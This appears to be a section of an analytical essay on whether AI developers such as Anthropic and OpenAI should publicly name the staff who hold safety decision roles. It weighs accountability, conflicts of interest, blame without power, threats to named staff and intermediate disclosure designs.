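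Kaplan told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", in a passage that Futurism quoted. He added that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". So a named person publicly defended the decision, in plain language that critics could quote against him.

Kaplan's role as RSO is probably not why this happened. Both Futurism and Issuepedia identify him as chief science officer, and Anthropic could have offered TIME an interview with him in that role even if nobody outside the company had known who the RSO was. The title still matters because the RSO proposes changes to the policy and handles reports of breaches. A journalist who knew that Kaplan was the last known RSO could have asked whether he had proposed this change and whether he had any reservations about it.

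The public also got fuller explanations from other people. Anthropic published an unsigned post the same day, arguing that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version but isn't known to have held a safety decision role, wrote a detailed defence under his own name.

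Kaplan was under no obligation to speak to TIME, and he isn't known to have suffered any consequence for what he said. In Bovens's terms, he gave an explanation and the public passed judgement, but mostly on Anthropic. Williams and Freund wrote that some people had lost trust in Anthropic's commitments, and the blogger thezvi complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises many people relied on when making important decisions.

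### Knowing whose judgement counts

The new policy itself provides a better argument for naming the RSO. Anthropic now asks for a "strong argument" that certain risks are low, and thezvi says that presumably Anthropic decides whether an argument is strong enough. He agrees with another critic that the chief executive and the RSO can decide whatever they like, regardless of what the reports conclude, unless some other body has a veto. The arrangement therefore depends on trust. He doesn't call for Anthropic to publish the RSO's name, but it is hard to decide how far to trust someone without knowing who they are.

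One participant in an online discussion wrote that the policy's more subjective standards depended on what Kaplan and Dario Amodei thought reasonable, and that both men were much less worried than the participant about AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend. Because Kaplan is named, outsiders can compare that description with what he has written, which they could not do for "a designated member of staff". In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum on AI risk, Kaplan wrote that AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, perhaps starting within the coming decade.

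### Conflicts of interest

Kaplan had publicly identified himself as a cofounder ten months before he became RSO, at the top of his Senate statement. Anthropic connected this to the role in October 2024, when it called both Kaplan and his predecessor, Sam McCandlish, "Co-Founder" in the sentence announcing the handover. Silicon Republic's *Anthropic updates policy to address AI risks* also identified both men as cofounders. Without the announcement, outsiders would have known that Anthropic had seven cofounders and an RSO, but not that the RSO was one of the seven.

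Because Anthropic named Kaplan, people noticed that he held shares in the company, but there is little sign that they treated this as a problem. Silicon Republic mentioned it as background. A LessWrong commenter who objected to relying on Kaplan's and Amodei's personal judgement did not cite their shares. Naming an officeholder lets people check for conflicts of interest, but someone still has to care enough to raise them.

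Karnofsky's case shows how much a list of officeholders can miss. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Fortune (2025) learned from two anonymous sources that he was working on the RSP. Anthropic confirmed this, describing him only as "a member of the technical staff" who reported to Kaplan, the RSO. A year later he had led the biggest rewrite of the policy so far. The president receives complaints about the RSO, so her husband has worked for the person she might have to investigate. These ties may never have affected a decision, and Karnofsky had a long record in AI safety before he joined. But a rule requiring Anthropic to name its RSO would not have revealed them, because Karnofsky wasn't the RSO.

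### Vacancies and reputations

A departure is easier to spot when the public knows who holds the post. Obsolete could recognise the importance of Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's new job in April 2025 because Sam Altman had named him as a leader of the Preparedness team nine months earlier. Outsiders don't know who most members of the SAG are, so they are less likely to notice when one leaves.

However, noticing that an officeholder has left doesn't get the post filled. OpenAI advertised for a new Head of Preparedness about eight months after Obsolete's story. Public attention may have contributed to the advertisement, but it evidently didn't hurry the company much.

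The argument from reputation is that people take more care when they would be publicly blamed for a failure. It probably applies weakly to Kaplan, who was already prominent as a scientist and cofounder, and more strongly to someone known mainly for the safety role. Even then, people need to be able to recognise a failure, as investors could when audited companies had to correct their accounts. Williams and Freund argue that the old promise to pause raised the "reputational stakes" of releasing a model without adequate safeguards, because doing so would have attracted scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators. Under the new policy, Anthropic can report that the risk is unacceptably high and still justify going ahead, which they don't expect to cause the same reaction. If they are right, Anthropic reduced the RSO's personal reputational risk in February without changing what the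 public knew about who held the job.

### Blame without power

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the impact of a crash. In Elish's cases, which include pilots using automated controls, blaming the human operator protects the technology and its makers.

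Elish was writing about operators, and nobody seems to have applied her idea to naming safety officers at AI developers. But it fits OpenAI's Head of Preparedness well, because the role has a grand title and no formal say over releases. If an OpenAI model had caused a disaster in the spring of 2026, Dylan Scandinaro would have been an obvious person to blame, even though Altman or his designee would have made the final decision.

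The objection applies much less to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, because a release can't properly go ahead without the officer's approval. It is therefore mostly an objection to naming officers who lack that kind of authority. It is also still hypothetical, since no AI developer is publicly known to have blamed an accident on a named safety officer.

One possible remedy is to give the named person more power. In an online discussion of OpenAI's framework, one participant proposed letting the chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the head of the Preparedness team veto models. Another replied that a veto would change who got the job, because a company will choose more carefully when the person can stop a release. OpenAI might be safer with an independent-minded head who has to persuade people than with a compliant one who never uses the veto. This is speculation, but publicity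 could have a similar effect if a company filled a prominent post with someone who is good at reassuring journalists.

### Decisions with many authors

The political theorist Dennis Thompson, who named the problem of many hands in 1980, thought that each official should answer for what they contributed. In his view, blaming only the person at the top, or everyone collectively, let individuals off too easily. Others sometimes treat the problem as a reason not to single anyone out.

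For example, Karnofsky led the drafting of version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP, the board has to approve changes to the policy, and Kaplan defended the new version in the press. It would be unfair to Kaplan to call it his decision, and although "Anthropic's decision" is accurate, it doesn't tell the public who did what. A developer can avoid both problems by stating each person's part in a sentence or two.

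OpenAI's division of the work among three research leaders suggests a related objection, that specialists may judge risks in their own fields better than one officer could. An expert on pathogens may be a poor judge of hacking tools, and a single head might only add a layer of management. This is a reason not to put one officer in charge, but it doesn't count against disclosure, because OpenAI could publish the three leaders' names without changing how they work.

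Some critics of the developers also want to spread authority. thezvi would require the chief executive, the RSO, the board and the trust to all approve any substantial increase in capability, and would like some technical staff to have vetoes too. If dozens of engineers could block a model, publishing their names would expose many people for little benefit. But the public would still have reason to know who approved a model after an engineer tried to block it.

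### Threats to named staff

People at AI companies face real danger. In April 2026, Sam Altman's home in San Francisco was attacked twice in three days, first with a Molotov cocktail and then with gunfire. Authorities said hatred of AI motivated the first attack, according to *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson condemned violence against anyone, "regardless of the AI lab they work at" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

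The suspect in the first attack reportedly had a list of other AI leaders' names and addresses, and the FBI reportedly warned everyone on it. These details deserve some caution because they come from *Altman Attack Suspect Named Other AI Leaders*, an article on a little-known news site. If they are accurate, a would-be attacker had already compiled the kind of list that opponents of naming worry about.

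The targets in these cases were prominent executives, and a disclosure rule would not have made their names any more public. In an earlier scare, in November 2025, no target was named. OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after an alleged threat from someone previously associated with the activist group Stop AI, and an internal message warned of physical harm to "OpenAI employees" in general. Keeping the SAG's membership confidential would not have protected anyone from that threat.

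There seems to be no public case of a safety officer receiving threats because a developer named them. This is only weak evidence that naming is safe, since few developers have named anyone below the top and victims often keep quiet. Naming probably adds little risk for Kaplan or for Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's SSC, because they are already public figures. It could add much more for a mid-level researcher on the SAG, who has no security detail and is not publicly known. Refusing to name anyone is hard to justify on these grounds, but an exception for people in serious danger, like the one in the EU's audit rules, seems necessary.

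### Frank advice

Advisers may also speak less freely if the public knows who they are. Civil services have long used this argument to justify keeping officials' advice confidential, though nobody seems to be making it in the debate about AI developers. A SAG member who privately thinks a model is too dangerous might hesitate to argue for delay if colleagues, investors and customers could find out. Another member might always recommend delay in order to look responsible. Auditors may have been overcautious for a similar reason after the American naming rule, when they issued more false warnings that clients might not survive.

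Keeping the membership of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) confidential doesn't protect members from the company's leadership, which appoints them and can already hold their advice against them. Publishing their names might even help protect them, because outsiders could then notice if leadership dropped a member whose advice it disliked. The case for secrecy is stronger for each member's recommendations, which a developer can keep private while publishing the names.

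### Intermediate designs

A developer has options between naming everyone and naming no one. The table compares four of them by how far they meet the main objections.

| Design | Blame without power | Many hands | Threats | Less frank advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give names only to a regulator | Partly, if the regulator also learns each person's powers | Partly, because the regulator can ask who else took part | Yes, unless the names leak | Mostly |
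| Name a committee's chair but not its members | No, if the committee only advises | No | For the members only | For the members only |
| Publish every change of officeholder, with a reason | Slightly, because a company would have to explain a removal after an accident | No | No | No |
| Name whoever approved a particular release | Mostly, because only people with the power to approve would appear | Partly, because advisers would not appear | No | Mostly |

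**Naming officeholders only to a regulator** suits staff most exposed to threats, but the public then has to rely on the regulator to notice a conflict of interest or a long vacancy. A regulator told in confidence that the RSO was a cofounder might not have seen a conflict, and nobody else could have raised the issue. Nobody prominent seems to be campaigning for this approach to safety decision roles, although the first version of New York's RAISE Act came fairly close to it.

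Naming only the chair would suit the SAG, though OpenAI would have to update the name often. The company is already more open about the SSC. When Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation published a statement from the board's chair that cited his technical judgement and his government work on AI safety and standards. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would also join the SSC alongside Kolter. Directors are easier to name than staff because they expect their roles to be public, and this appointment was also good news for OpenAI.

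**Publishing every change** reveals the most about vacancies and removals. The stated reasons would be its weak point, because the company would write them. OpenAI and the three safety researchers it dismissed in October gave incompatible accounts of why they left, and an official notice would have contained only the company's. Letting departing officers add a short statement would help, unless they had signed an agreement that discouraged it. This design extends the Basel rule on chief risk officers, and no one in the AI debate seems to be advocating it either.

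Naming whoever approved a release is the option that comes closest to having a current advocate. In Fortune, Sharma recommended that a developer that overrides a pause identify the decision-maker beforehand, though he had internal records in mind. If Anthropic printed both approvers' names on each Risk Report, it would also regularly confirm who the RSO was. The main drawback is the security risk, since the names would be attached to a specific model that some people might be very angry about. The approvers could also become defensive, although a little extra caution before releasing a dangerous model is not clearly bad.

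A developer could also give the decision to people whose names are already public. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require the board to approve any model above a certain capability level. The directors' names are in the prospectus, so this would expose nobody new, and the people answering for the decision would have the power to make it. But directors meet only occasionally and depend on staff for information. If the board approved whatever the RSO submitted, outsiders would know the seven directors' names but not whose judgement had determined the decision.
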